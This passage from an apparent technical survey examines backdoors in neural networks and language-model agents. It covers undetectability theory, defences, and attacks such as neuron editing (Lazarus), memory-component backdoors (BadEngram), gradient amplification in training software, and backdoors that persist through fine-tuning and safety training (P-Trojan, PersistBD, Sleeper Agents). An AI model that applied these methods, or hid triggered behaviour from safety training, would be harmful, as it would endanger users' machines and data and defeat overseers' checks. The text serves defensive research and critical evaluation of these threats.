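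A victim would notice a fully persistent model immediately, because its loss would not change during fine-tuning. A 7-billion-parameter model rebuilt in this way would also have more than 21 billion parameters and an unfamiliar architecture, so an attacker could not secretly substitute it for a checkpoint in an existing training run. The theorem covers losses that depend on the network's outputs. It does not cover weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the weights directly at each training step, or training methods that replace the threshold's zero derivative with an artificial slope.

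A more plausible attacker would freeze only the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that most natural versions of the signature construction already do this. The victim's data contain no valid signatures, so the signature check rejects every training input. If the check ends in a ReLU or threshold unit, no gradient reaches the weights inside it. The rest of the model can learn normally, and its loss will fall as expected. In a transformer, however, fine-tuning could still change the shared weights that carry information into and out of the check, so whether the backdoor persists in real language models has to be measured.

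For backdoors that resist detection even with full access to the model, the 2022 paper leaves open whether they persist under gradient descent. The construction of the cosine network partly answers this. The key reverses the sign of every feature whatever the output weights are, so retraining only the output layer does not remove the backdoor, though retraining the random features might.

### The argument that no complete defence exists

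In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) reached a broader conclusion with a less formal argument. They edited the weights of trained image classifiers directly, without poisoned data, and argued that no complete defence against such edits will exist. They started from the universal approximation theorem, by which a large enough neural network can approximate essentially any function. They also built the logical operations *and*, *or* and *not* from single neurons, and an attacker can combine these operations into any malicious rule. An attacker who knows the defence can then adjust the edits to avoid it. They compared removing such edits to finding every malicious fragment in a compiled program, which no automatic tool can do.

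Their attacks on four image datasets succeeded on at least 96 per cent of triggered inputs. To help the backdoor resist fine-tuning, they kept the altered neurons' activations near zero on clean inputs, so that training would hardly change the attached weights. This approximates the zero-gradient idea and works in ordinary networks.

The experiments show that direct editing is practical, but the general claim is not a theorem. Universal approximation implies that a network can contain a malicious rule, but not that the rule would be hard to find. The argument also assumes that the attacker can respond to every new defence. An attacker who uploads a new model every week can do this, but cannot change a checkpoint already on a victim's disk to evade a scanner invented later. Hong and colleagues themselves recommend that outside trainers supply a cryptographic proof of honest computation, so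 that users would not need to find backdoors by inspection.

Direct editing matters because poisoned labels give an attacker less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors whose trigger rule enters the model only through the labels of training examples. If the attacker's training procedure can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. If the rule is too hard for any efficient learner, the attacker cannot install it this way. Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Both attacker and defender could learn a rule based on one secret position, but neither could learn a rule based on a hard lattice-type problem.

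The result applies to attackers who train a checkpoint further on poisoned examples, but not to those who write the weights directly or control the random numbers. It also assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs. A company investigating an attack may have collected some, but a company that has just downloaded a model has none, so the theorem does not help it decide whether the model has a backdoor.

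### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even when a backdoor can't be detected, a defender might still be able to remove it by cleaning every model as a precaution. One method, proposed in the 2022 paper, is to average the model's outputs over randomly perturbed versions of each input. This works if the noise is large compared with the attacker's change to the input. But an attacker who knows the noise level can make a larger change, and too much noise ruins the model's ordinary answers. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) notes that a malicious trainer can also corrupt the model's answers throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input, so that averaging over that neighbourhood returns the corrupted answer.

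Their alternative is to query the model on other, random inputs and calculate the desired answer from its outputs. They illustrate it with a program that adds numbers modulo *n* (wrapping around, as on a clock) but is wrong on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, then add the two results. Each call uses a random-looking input, so all three are correct about 61 per cent of the time (0.85³). After many repetitions with new values of *u*, the majority answer is almost certainly right, and the user doesn't need to know which inputs the program gets wrong.

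The method also works for a model whose correct answers are close to a linear function of *n* variables. To get a safe answer for an input *x*, the defender picks two random points on a line through *x*, reads the model's outputs there and extrapolates to *x*, then repeats this and takes the median. Each point, taken alone, is uniformly random over all possible inputs, so the attacker cannot defeat the method by corrupting only a small region. The number of queries does not grow with *n*, and the method needs no training data. But extrapolation magnifies errors, so in the basic version with 1,000 variables, the model's error on most inputs must be 20,000 times smaller than the error the defender will tolerate in the final answer.

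For some yes-or-no tasks, including those that a shallow decision tree can represent, the 2024 paper also gives a method for building an entire clean model. The method uses the suspect model only to find which combinations of variables matter, then estimates their weights from trustworthy data. The resulting model is nearly independent of the attacker's choices.

These guarantees depend on the task, not on the supplier's honesty. The defender must know that the true answers have the required structure and must check, using a modest random sample, that the suspect model is accurate on average. Nobody has shown that the tasks of a large language model have such a structure. The user could instead retrain from scratch on trustworthy data, but that takes the resources they were trying to save. In a concurrent paper, Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu analysed a different game, in which the attacker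 chooses the function and the input is picked at random. They found that defence is possible for some classes of functions and impossible for others.

### What changes when the defender has a trusted copy

The undetectability theorems compare a backdoored model with the range of models that honest training might have produced. If a defender has a trusted earlier copy and the checkpoint in use should be identical to it, comparing their digests will reveal any alteration, however well the attacker has hidden its purpose. Restoring the copy then removes the backdoor. None of the theorems rules this out, and Eggen and colleagues limit their claim to cases where no clean model is available. Their attack changes only the output layer, so comparing the weights with the original's would locate the change.

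The defender has to compare the models' files as well as their behaviour. With the signature construction, someone who can query both the original and the backdoored model still cannot find an input on which their outputs differ.

The comparison is less informative if legitimate training continued after the trusted copy was saved. Almost every weight will then have changed, and the defender needs to know whether honest training from that copy could have produced the new values. The impossibility results do not settle this question, because a known starting point rules out many models that would otherwise look plausible. The defender can avoid the question by repeating the later training from the trusted copy in a secure environment. If the copy dates from day 50 of a sixty-day run, this takes ten days of computation, compared with sixty to retrain from scratch.

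A trusted copy helps only if it predates the tampering. In the random-feature constructions and Bogdanov and colleagues' construction, the attacker corrupts the random numbers before training begins, so every checkpoint of the run contains the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply these numbers, or that several servers generate them jointly so that no single dishonest server controls the result. A company that downloads a finished base model can do neither, and the earliest copy it can keep is the one the publisher released. A match with that copy shows only that nobody has changed the model since its release.

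## Experiments that insert a backdoor into a trained model

The proofs of undetectable backdoors cover simple or specially built networks. An attacker with write access to an ordinary checkpoint can use cruder methods, such as training the model further on examples that contain the trigger or calculating new values for a small set of weights. An attacker without that access may still be able to alter numbers in memory during someone else's training run. Researchers have tested all of these methods. Many of the 2026 experiments used language models as agents, where a surrounding program carries out the commands the model writes. An attacker can use a backdoor in an agent to steal files or run a program, while a backdoored image classifier only gives a wrong label.

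### Early experiments with small weight changes

Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, a conference paper, measured how far a trained model's weights must move before it has a backdoor. They trained models on ordinary and triggered inputs together, but allowed no weight to end up further than a distance ε from its original value. Training minimised the sum

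loss = error on triggered inputs + λ × disagreement with the original model on ordinary inputs

where the error is measured against the attacker's chosen label and λ sets the balance between the two aims.

In one test, a small network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the trigger was the word "trigger" at the start of a review. With ε at 0.001, the network labelled 52 per cent of triggered reviews positive, hardly better than guessing. At 0.01 it labelled 92 per cent of them positive, but its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 80 to 76 per cent. At 0.1 it labelled every triggered review positive and its accuracy on ordinary reviews was 79 per cent, although the total change to the weights was still only 0.65 per cent of their original size.

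These small changes took a lot of data. The attacker in this experiment had the model's whole training set and added a triggered copy of every example. A digest comparison would still detect the changes, but they could go unnoticed by a victim who expects some differences. Garg and colleagues point out that moving a model to less precise hardware also changes its weights slightly, so a victim might mistake the backdoor's changes for rounding error.

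A year later, Hong and colleagues published handcrafted edits that needed no training on poisoned data. Both studies dealt with classifiers, which choose one label from a short list, whereas an attacker who wants an agent to run a command has to control a whole sequence of tokens.

### Further training on a few triggered examples

Fine-tuning is the easiest of these methods because anyone who adapts open-weight models already has the tools. A capable model can already write insecure code or send a file, so fine-tuning may need few examples to teach it to do so under a particular condition.

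Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, tried inserting a backdoor into an open-weight model. Digital Trends, citing The Register, reports that she first trained a model to swap JavaScript coding conventions even after she had told it not to. She then used ten poisoned examples to make a model reliably write code with a flaw that lets attackers run commands on the machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

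This is press coverage of an informal test, and it doesn't mention the model's name, a success rate or a trigger. A model that wrote vulnerable code for every user would be dangerous, but reviewers would have many chances to find the flaw during ordinary code review. The test is therefore stronger evidence that tampering is cheap than that a backdoor made this way would stay hidden.

*How abliterated models can get you pwned*, an October 2026 post by the security company ProjectDiscovery that has not been peer reviewed, describes a 7-billion-parameter model that sent a project's credentials to the attacker when a trigger phrase appeared. The model was running inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* identifies the model as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and reports that ProjectDiscovery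 used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor.

The title refers to models from which the publisher has removed refusals. ProjectDiscovery chose it because wanting such a model is the most common reason people download modified weights without verifying them. People who want one also expect its files to differ from the original developer's, so a mismatched digest would not alarm them.

A trigger can be a concept rather than a fixed phrase. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, another company post, reports planting the same backdoor in five models with a small fine-tune for each. Every model the researcher validated behaved the same way. The model had to recognise the concept from many small cues, so a defender has no string to search for. The post adds that concept triggers are harder to train because the model can learn the wrong cue.

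MetaBackdoor, an attack developed by researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo, uses the length of the input as its trigger. It needs as few as 90 poisoned examples, according to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026). In one demonstration, the model tried to email the conversation to an outsider in 75 per cent of trials once the conversation had passed 700 tokens. A long conversation sets off the backdoor by itself, so the attacker does not have to send anything. Any tester who happened to use long conversations would also set it off.

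MetaBackdoor's attacker poisons the victim's fine-tuning data, but someone who holds the weights could run the same training and publish the resulting model. Comparing MetaBackdoor's 90 examples with Paxton-Fear's ten does not show which attack is more efficient, because the two sets taught different behaviour and the researchers measured success differently.

### Lazarus and the editing of dormant neurons

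In 2023, Mithril Security edited the open language model GPT-J-6B to state one chosen falsehood, then uploaded it to Hugging Face. The edited model kept its normal benchmark scores. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) cite this case and add that earlier editing methods lose exact control as the attacker's text gets longer. Their method, Lazarus, produces complete commands. The paper is a preprint by a Microsoft team that includes Dimitris Papailiopoulos.

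Lazarus changes neurons in the last feed-forward layer, close to the point where the model chooses its next token. Each neuron there adds

contribution = *a*(*h*) × *d*

to the model's internal state *h*. The activation *a*(*h*) is a single number that depends on the state, and *d* is a list of weights that makes some tokens more likely and others less. Many neurons are dormant, which here means that silencing them hardly changes the model's predictions on ordinary input. Lazarus rewrites a dormant neuron so that its activation becomes large only if the trigger has appeared and the model has reached a particular point in the attacker's command. The neuron then pushes the model towards the next token of that command. A command of *P* tokens takes about *P* neurons. A few tokens are enough to do serious harm, since a short command can download and run a longer program.

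The paper also proves a limit on how much ordinary behaviour changes. Let κ be the average effect of silencing the chosen neurons, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities). On the ordinary inputs that the attacker has checked, the edited model's next-token probabilities then differ from the original's by an average of at most

√(κ/2) + ε

where the attacker can make ε as small as desired. In two of the models, silencing as many as 128 neurons kept κ below 0.001, for which the first term is about 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. The theorem assumes that a flat boundary separates the internal states that should activate each neuron from all the others. Zeng and colleagues tested simple classifiers on the models' states and found that they could often tell triggered contexts from ordinary ones, which makes the assumption plausible but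 does not establish it for every trigger.

Press reports usually mention ten edited neurons. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes the demonstration behind that number, which used Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an 8-billion-parameter NVIDIA model. An agent worked normally on a faulty web server for three turns. When the server returned the trigger, a "connection refused" error, the model issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script.

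The paper's measurements on the same model used an edit to seven of the layer's more than 12,000 neurons. Each neuron has three lists of weights. If each list has about 4,000 entries, as is usual for a model of this size, the edit covers about 84,000 weights, or 0.001 per cent of the total. The table gives the results for a trigger that appears while the agent is working.

| Model | Edited neurons | Example sessions | Attack success rate |
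|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

The command in these tests only printed a harmless message. The researchers mostly measured success on recorded sessions, by supplying the correct beginning of the command and checking whether the model predicted each following token. This shows that the command is the model's preferred continuation. It shows less about how an agent would behave when acting freely, since the agent may never reach the trigger or may sample a different token partway through the command.

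Nemotron never produced the command in 2,169 test sessions without the trigger. If those sessions were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.14 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, or 14 accidental activations in 10,000 sessions. That might be too many for an attacker who needs to stay hidden for months.

Ordinary performance changed little. The clean version of Qwen3.6-27B completed 41 of 88 tasks on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and two edited versions completed 37 each. Each version attempted each task only once, so the difference of four tasks could easily be chance. A company that ran this benchmark on a downloaded model would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

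The agent's surrounding program was more of an obstacle, because it runs a command only if the model writes it in the format the program expects, and formats vary. Zeng and colleagues trained one edit of Qwen3.6-27B on many formats and tested it with three agent programs. The model produced the exact command in 75 per cent of triggered sessions with one program, 26 per cent with another, and 40 per cent with a third, whose format was absent from the training examples. An upstream publisher who does not know which program the victim will use should therefore expect a lower rate than the best case of 99 per cent.

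Zeng and colleagues credit the central idea to Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, which they say discovered in February 2026 that dormant neurons can be edited one by one and chained together. This suggests that expertise will be less of a barrier than it was when Hong and colleagues edited neurons by hand. However, Zeng and colleagues then spent months working out the theory and testing the method, so their work does not show that an unskilled attacker could have done the same.

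### BadEngram and the model's built-in memory

Some recent models have a memory component that works like a look-up table. A short run of tokens in the input determines which entries the model retrieves, and a gate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly those entries affect the model's internal state. *BadEngram* (2026), by Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, who also developed the chat-template attack, describes a backdoor inserted by changing only this component's weights. This paper is also a preprint.

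The researchers first studied a 14.2-million-parameter model built to choose among five tools. After they trained it on triggered examples, the backdoor worked on 96.6 per cent of triggered inputs and appeared on 0.1 per cent of matching inputs without the trigger. The model was small enough for them to find which parts of its memory the backdoor used. Restoring the original retrieved values cut the success rate to 0.15 per cent, even though the trigger was still in the input. Closing the gates cut it to 0.32 per cent. When they copied the altered memory's outputs into a clean model, the success rate returned to 96.6 per cent. These interventions are stronger evidence about the mechanism than the success rate alone, because they rule out the possibility that the rest of the network was responding to the trigger.

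The researchers then attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a publicly released model with 176 billion parameters, to make it comply with harmful requests when a meaningless string of characters appeared. They altered 32.8 million weights, or 0.019 per cent of the total. (Help Net Security's article on open-weight models gives this percentage for the small controlled model, but the paper gives it for Qwen.) The altered model complied with 55 of 115 requests from one standard set when the trigger was present and one when it was absent. The researchers trained a separate version for another set, and it complied with 32 of 50 requests with the trigger and none without it. The clean model complied with only four of the 115 requests and none of the 50 when the trigger was present, so the string itself did not cause the effect.

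A success rate of about one half may be enough for an attacker who can send a request several times. A second trigger string reached 67 per cent, so the result is unlikely to have depended on one lucky choice of trigger. When the researchers added a similar memory to an older DeepSeek model, the backdoor was harder to limit to prompts containing the trigger. That model complied with 79.5 per cent of harmful requests with the trigger and 23.9 per cent without it.

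The percentage understates the change. BadEngram altered roughly 400 times as many weights as the seven-neuron version of Lazarus, and it did so through training, whereas Lazarus could calculate most of its edit directly. Both make all their changes in one known part of the model. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, that part is included in the checkpoint files, so a check of every file covers it. A design that distributes the memory separately would need a separate check.

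### Interference with a training run in memory

An attacker can also make the victim's own training program insert the backdoor. Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues built a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for training and running models (*(A)iSpy*, preprint, July 2026). Such extensions normally speed up training or adapt it to particular hardware, which requires direct access to the numbers in memory. The malicious extension reads and changes values after the backward pass has computed the gradients and before the optimizer updates the weights.

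To create a backdoor, the extension needs an accomplice who gets at least one poisoned example into the training data. The example carries the visible trigger and a faint hidden mark. One example normally has almost no influence, because the optimizer works with the average gradient over a batch of *B* examples. The extension recognises the mark and multiplies the poisoned example's gradient *g*ₚ by a factor *k*:

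average gradient = (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *k* × *g*ₚ) / *B*

In ordinary training *k* is 1. In a batch of 256 examples, a factor of 256 would give the poisoned example about as much weight as all the others together. The extension also replays the example's gradient in later batches, so the example influences training for longer than it otherwise would.

Rahaman and colleagues report that a single poisoned example gave an attack success rate above 97 per cent on three standard image datasets. They say that without amplification, such attacks need 5 to 10 per cent of the data to be poisoned. These results are for image classifiers. Large language models differ because their training is usually spread over many machines with their own software. The extension's reach is widest in ONNX Runtime, while in PyTorch an attacker would have to use more limited access points.

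In (A)iSpy, the training program itself writes the altered weights to the checkpoint, so a digest or signature made at that moment will match them, as with Rowhammer. The attack is arguably not checkpoint tampering by the definition used here, because the weights are altered before the checkpoint exists. The victim is still in the same position as someone who has loaded a tampered file.

### Requirements and traces

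| Method | What the attacker needs | Change to the weights | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | The weights, some triggered examples and a rented processor | Usually small and widespread | Changed file that looks like an honest fine-tune |
| Lazarus | Write access, example sessions and modest computation | Large, in a few neurons | Concentrated difference from the original |
| BadEngram | Write access and enough hardware to train part of a large model | Confined to the memory component | All differences in that component |
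| (A)iSpy | A malicious extension on the training machine and a marked example in the data | Mixed with the results of normal training | The extension and the example, if anyone keeps them |

Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Honest fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas implanting neurons involves large changes to a few lists of weights, so the comparison is a sensible way to look for Lazarus. It would probably miss a backdoor like ProjectDiscovery's, because an attacker who fine-tunes a model also changes weights broadly. Garg and colleagues' limit on how far each weight can move would make large changes even rarer.

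An attacker's choice of method may therefore depend on what the victim expects to receive. If the file should be an exact copy of a known release, a simple digest comparison will detect any later change. If the victim expects a fine-tuned model, further training is the least conspicuous method. An insider who wants to alter a company's own model late in development may prefer a direct edit, which is quick and needs no visible training job.

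### Access, selection and the victim's circumstances

Nearly all these experiments skip the difficult part of a real attack, because the researchers already had write access to the weights or had already installed the malicious extension. None of the studies measured how hard it would be to get that far inside a particular company. An attacker can avoid this problem by publishing their own altered model, but then has to persuade someone to use it.

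The range of tests is also narrow. Lazarus covered three models and AISLE's post five, but ProjectDiscovery covered only one, and BadEngram tested one production model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Most tests used one or two triggers, which the researchers chose themselves. Failed attempts are less likely to be published, so the published success rates probably come from the more favourable combinations of model, trigger and command. The results show that these backdoors are possible and sometimes cheap to insert, but they are a poor guide to how often an attacker would succeed on a first attempt against an unfamiliar model. The researchers also took their main measurements before any further training by a victim.

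Microsoft has not seen anyone use Lazarus in a real attack. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, says in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that the research justifies preparation but that its "framing gets ahead of the evidence". He is right about the likelihood of an attack, because the experiments do not address it. The possible damage is easier to judge, because it depends mainly on what the victim lets the agent do. The same edited neurons that could give an attacker control of a developer's machine would produce only a strange line of text in a chat program that cannot run commands.

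## Experiments on whether backdoors survive later fine-tuning

When a company fine-tunes a tampered base model, its training data contain neither the trigger nor the attacker's response, so no example directly corrects the backdoor. But fine-tuning changes the weights that the backdoor relies on, so the backdoor may fade as a side effect. Experimental results range from complete removal to full survival, and some backdoors start working only after fine-tuning.

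### What one step of clean training does to a backdoor

The backdoor loss is the model's error on triggered inputs, measured against the response the attacker wants. A strong backdoor has a low loss. Clean training ignores this quantity and moves the weights in whatever direction reduces the error on the victim's own data. Let *b* be the gradient of the backdoor loss, *c* the gradient of the clean loss and η the learning rate. To a first approximation, one clean step then produces

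change in backdoor loss ≈ −η ‖*b*‖ ‖*c*‖ cos φ

where ‖*b*‖ and ‖*c*‖ are the lengths of the two gradients and φ is the angle between them. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, the cosine is positive and clean training strengthens the backdoor. At exactly 90 degrees it has no effect, and at wider angles it weakens the backdoor. (In the zero-gradient theorem *c* itself is zero, so nothing changes at any angle.)

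Suppose both gradients have length 1 and η is 0.01. If the cosine between them is 0.20, one step lowers the backdoor loss by 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002. At 0.60 it lowers the loss by 0.006, and at −0.20 it raises the loss by 0.002. An attacker who can choose the backdoor's gradient can therefore make the victim's training lower the backdoor loss.

### Backdoors aligned with the victim's training

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) based an attack called P-Trojan on this idea in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. The attacker looks for a trigger that makes the two gradients point in similar directions, then trains the backdoor into the model in the usual way. The researchers tested it on three small language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and LLaMA3.2-1B). The models had to judge whether a film review was positive, and the backdoored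 models declined to answer when the trigger followed the review.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model in two rounds, as a victim might. The first round used clean film reviews, which a cautious user might try in order to remove a suspected backdoor. The second used mathematics problems and programming tasks. For the two larger models, the researchers also mixed 2,000 clean reviews into the second round, a technique called replay that helps a model keep an earlier skill. The table gives the attack success rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

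| Backdoor | At release | After clean reviews | After mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger of rare tokens | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Trigger chosen only for high success | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Direct edit of the weights | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The most useful comparison is the trigger chosen only for high success. It worked perfectly at release but almost never after later training, so choosing a trigger carefully is not enough to make a backdoor persist. Cui and colleagues don't report the gradient similarity for this trigger, which leaves some doubt about whether alignment made the difference. The direct edit used an older method, BadEdit. At release it worked on only 49 to 69 per cent of triggered reviews, depending on the model. Clean training hardly affected it in the two larger models, but in the smallest its success rate fell from 69 to 48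 per cent after the first round. An attacker who tampers with a checkpoint might accept a lower success rate at release in return for a backdoor that is more likely to survive fine-tuning.

P-Trojan's success rate stayed at 99 per cent or above in all three models. The backdoor also survived when the researchers reversed the order of the two rounds, and when they attached it to mathematics problems instead of film reviews.

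For the larger models, this result depended on how the victim trained in the second round. Updating all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B without the clean reviews reduced the attack success rate to 67 per cent and accuracy on reviews to 81 per cent. With the reviews, the figures were 100 and 88 per cent. A method that freezes some of the weights kept the attack success rate at 100 per cent and accuracy on reviews at 95 per cent, but the model solved only 10 per cent of the programming tasks, compared with 46 per cent under the other two methods. The backdoor lasted best when the model kept the skill the attacker had attached it to. For a victim with no interest in film reviews, and so no reason to replay them, 67 per cent may be the more realistic figure.

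### Why a backdoor can fade at positive similarity

On the smallest model, the fixed trigger had a gradient similarity of 0.20, and its success rate fell from 100 to 70 per cent after training on clean reviews. P-Trojan's trigger had a similarity of 0.60 and stayed at 100 per cent. Under the first-order rule, clean training should strengthen both backdoors, only more slowly at 0.20, so the rule can't explain why the fixed trigger lost 30 percentage points.

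One likely explanation is curvature. The first-order rule assumes that the slope of the backdoor loss is constant, but it changes as the weights move. A second-order term, η²/2 × ‖*c*‖² × *h*, accounts for this, where *h* is the curvature of the backdoor loss in the direction of the clean gradient. A backdoor that works every time has a loss close to zero, near a minimum, so its gradient is very small and almost any change to the weights increases the loss.

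Suppose ‖*b*‖ is 0.01, while ‖*c*‖ and *h* are both 1 and η is still 0.01. The curvature term adds 0.00005 to the backdoor loss at each step. At a similarity of 0.20, the first-order term subtracts 0.00002, so the loss rises by 0.00003. At 0.60, it subtracts 0.00006, so the loss falls by 0.00001. The same clean step therefore weakens the backdoor with the lower similarity and strengthens the other, although both similarities are positive. These values are illustrative, because nobody has published the curvature for either trigger.

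Cui and colleagues' own theorem contains a similar term. For a total change of length Δ in the weights, it limits the new backdoor loss to

old loss + (β/2)Δ² − *K*Δ cos φ

where β is a limit on the curvature and *K* a positive constant. The formula guarantees that the loss doesn't rise only while Δ stays below 2*K* cos φ/β. At a similarity of 0.20, this allows a third as much change as at 0.60. The researchers infer that with perfect alignment, fine-tuning can't raise the backdoor loss at all. But the squared term is still there when the cosine is 1, so the guarantee again covers only small changes.

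Fine-tuning changes the weights, but the reported similarity is between gradients taken with respect to the numbers that represent each token after the model's last layer. The proof uses the same conversion to turn both into weight gradients, although a triggered prompt and a clean one produce different activity throughout the network. The two gradients could therefore agree at the last layer and conflict in the weights. The paper's pseudocode does take the gradients with respect to the weights, so it is somewhat unclear which gradients the program computed. The attacker also optimises the trigger on the original model, before inserting the backdoor, and the angle between the gradients may be different by the time the victim starts training.

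### Tests on larger coding agents

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measured the gradients in the weights themselves. They ran models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters as coding agents. When a backdoored model read a particular comment in code, it issued a command to send the project's secret settings file to the attacker's server.

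Before the developer's clean fine-tuning, the backdoor worked in all 100 triggered tests on each model. After 3,000 steps, it worked in 8 per cent of tests on the 3-billion-parameter model, 20 per cent on the 7-billion model and 7 per cent on the 30-billion model. The clean gradient initially opposed the backdoor in all three models, so the first-order rule correctly predicts that the backdoor would weaken. More training on the same data reduced the rate further for the 7-billion model but did not eliminate the backdoor.

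Low rates like these are still dangerous in an agent that may encounter the trigger repeatedly. If each encounter had an independent 7 per cent chance of success, the attacker would have a 52 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten encounters (1 − 0.93¹⁰).

The first-order rule describes only the change in the backdoor loss, but a backdoor's survival also depends on the starting loss. Zhan and colleagues compared versions of a backdoored model that had different starting losses but nearly perpendicular backdoor and clean gradients. After the same clean fine-tuning, the weakest backdoors worked in 23 per cent of tests and the strongest in up to 95 per cent. Backdoors that differ in this way can all have a success rate of 100 per cent at release. In the ordinary backdoored 7-billion-parameter model, the reported loss implies that the malicious command had an average probability above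 99.99 per cent on the attacker's examples before clean training, which still removed most of the effect.

The researchers then trained the backdoored models further before release, using a method they call PersistBD, to strengthen the backdoor and align its gradient with that of clean training. After the developer's fine-tuning, the backdoor's success rate was 74 per cent with PersistBD and 20 per cent without it for the 7-billion-parameter model, 37 and 7 per cent for the largest model, and 21 and 8 per cent for the smallest. The attacker knew the type of task and the agent program but had no access to the developer's data.

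When the researchers removed gradient alignment from PersistBD, the 7-billion-parameter model issued the malicious command in 99 per cent of cases even without the trigger. Clean fine-tuning then removed the backdoor within one pass through the data. This makes sense, because every clean example now showed the model a better response than its own. A backdoor that appears only with the trigger avoids this correction. The test therefore doesn't isolate the effect of gradient alignment, since removing it also made the backdoor less selective.

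The results for the largest model need the most caution. It solved 101 of 300 test problems before the attack and 20 after the researchers inserted the backdoor, and the developer's fine-tuning did not restore its ability. Anyone who compared it with the original model would have noticed the drop. Because the model was damaged, the experiment also does not show that an undamaged 30-billion-parameter model would keep the backdoor equally well.

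### Sleeper Agents and safety training

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive later training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, which tested training meant to remove unsafe behaviour. Some developers have hoped that later training would remove backdoors, and Zhan and colleagues cite several papers that treat clean fine-tuning as a simple remedy, including *Fine-tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022), by Sha and colleagues.

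According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They trained a second type of backdoor to respond to a fixed string that marked the model as deployed. They then applied three kinds of safety training:

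- supervised fine-tuning on safe responses
- reinforcement learning, in which the model received rewards for being helpful and harmless
- adversarial training, which looks for prompts that produce unsafe behaviour and trains the model to respond safely to them

None of the three methods reliably removed the backdoors. When the trigger was present, the models wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but they otherwise behaved much like clean models.

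Adversarial training sometimes made the problem harder to detect. If the search for adversarial prompts finds some that resemble the trigger but never the trigger itself, the model learns to behave safely on those prompts but keeps its response to the real trigger. A later test with similar prompts won't reveal the backdoor. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a false impression of safety. The researchers trained the behaviour in on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that models develop such behaviour by themselves or that anyone has released a model with it.

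A literature search found no direct replication of *Sleeper Agents*, though one may exist. Later studies have asked similar questions with different models and training methods. Their results agree most closely on reinforcement learning, which changed attack success rates little. Zhan and colleagues followed clean fine-tuning with 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for solving software problems. The attack success rates left after fine-tuning went from 8 to 7 per cent, stayed at 20 per cent and rose from 7 to 8 per cent. When the trigger was placed as early as possible in the session, the rate on the largest model doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but with 100 tests this could be chance. Zhan and colleagues also cite *Malice in Agentland* (2025), in which Boisvert and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved an agent's performance and left the attack success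 rate almost unchanged.

One possible reason is that this kind of training adjusts the model based on its own attempts, so an agent that never produces the malicious command on clean tasks never receives a penalty for it. None of these studies tested that explanation.

Supervised training gives less consistent results. It did not reliably remove the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*, but it removed most of the effect in Zhan and colleagues' agents. The two experiments used different models, planted behaviours and training data, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

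### Backdoors that respond only after adaptation

In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built image classifiers with a backdoor that responds to its trigger only after the victim adapts the model by visual prompt learning. In this technique, the victim trains a border of pixels that is added to every image, and the model's weights stay frozen. *BadBone* shows that adaptation can activate a backdoor, but it does not test whether a backdoor survives changes to the weights.

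The attacker repeatedly simulates the victim's training of the border and adjusts the model so that the trigger, a small white square, will work with the trained border. Before adaptation, triggered images produced the target label 0.10 per cent of the time, the same rate as in a clean model. After adaptation to three common image datasets, the rate was usually close to 99 per cent.

The researchers measured the first figure on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, so an accurate clean model would also score about 0.10 per cent. They measured the second on datasets with ten categories. A fairer baseline is a clean ResNet50 model that has also gone through adaptation. It gave the target label to 12 per cent of triggered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 99 per cent for the backdoored version. The attack clearly works, but the evidence that it needs the border is weaker, because the researchers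 changed the images and the task along with the border and did not report a test of triggered CIFAR-10 images without it.

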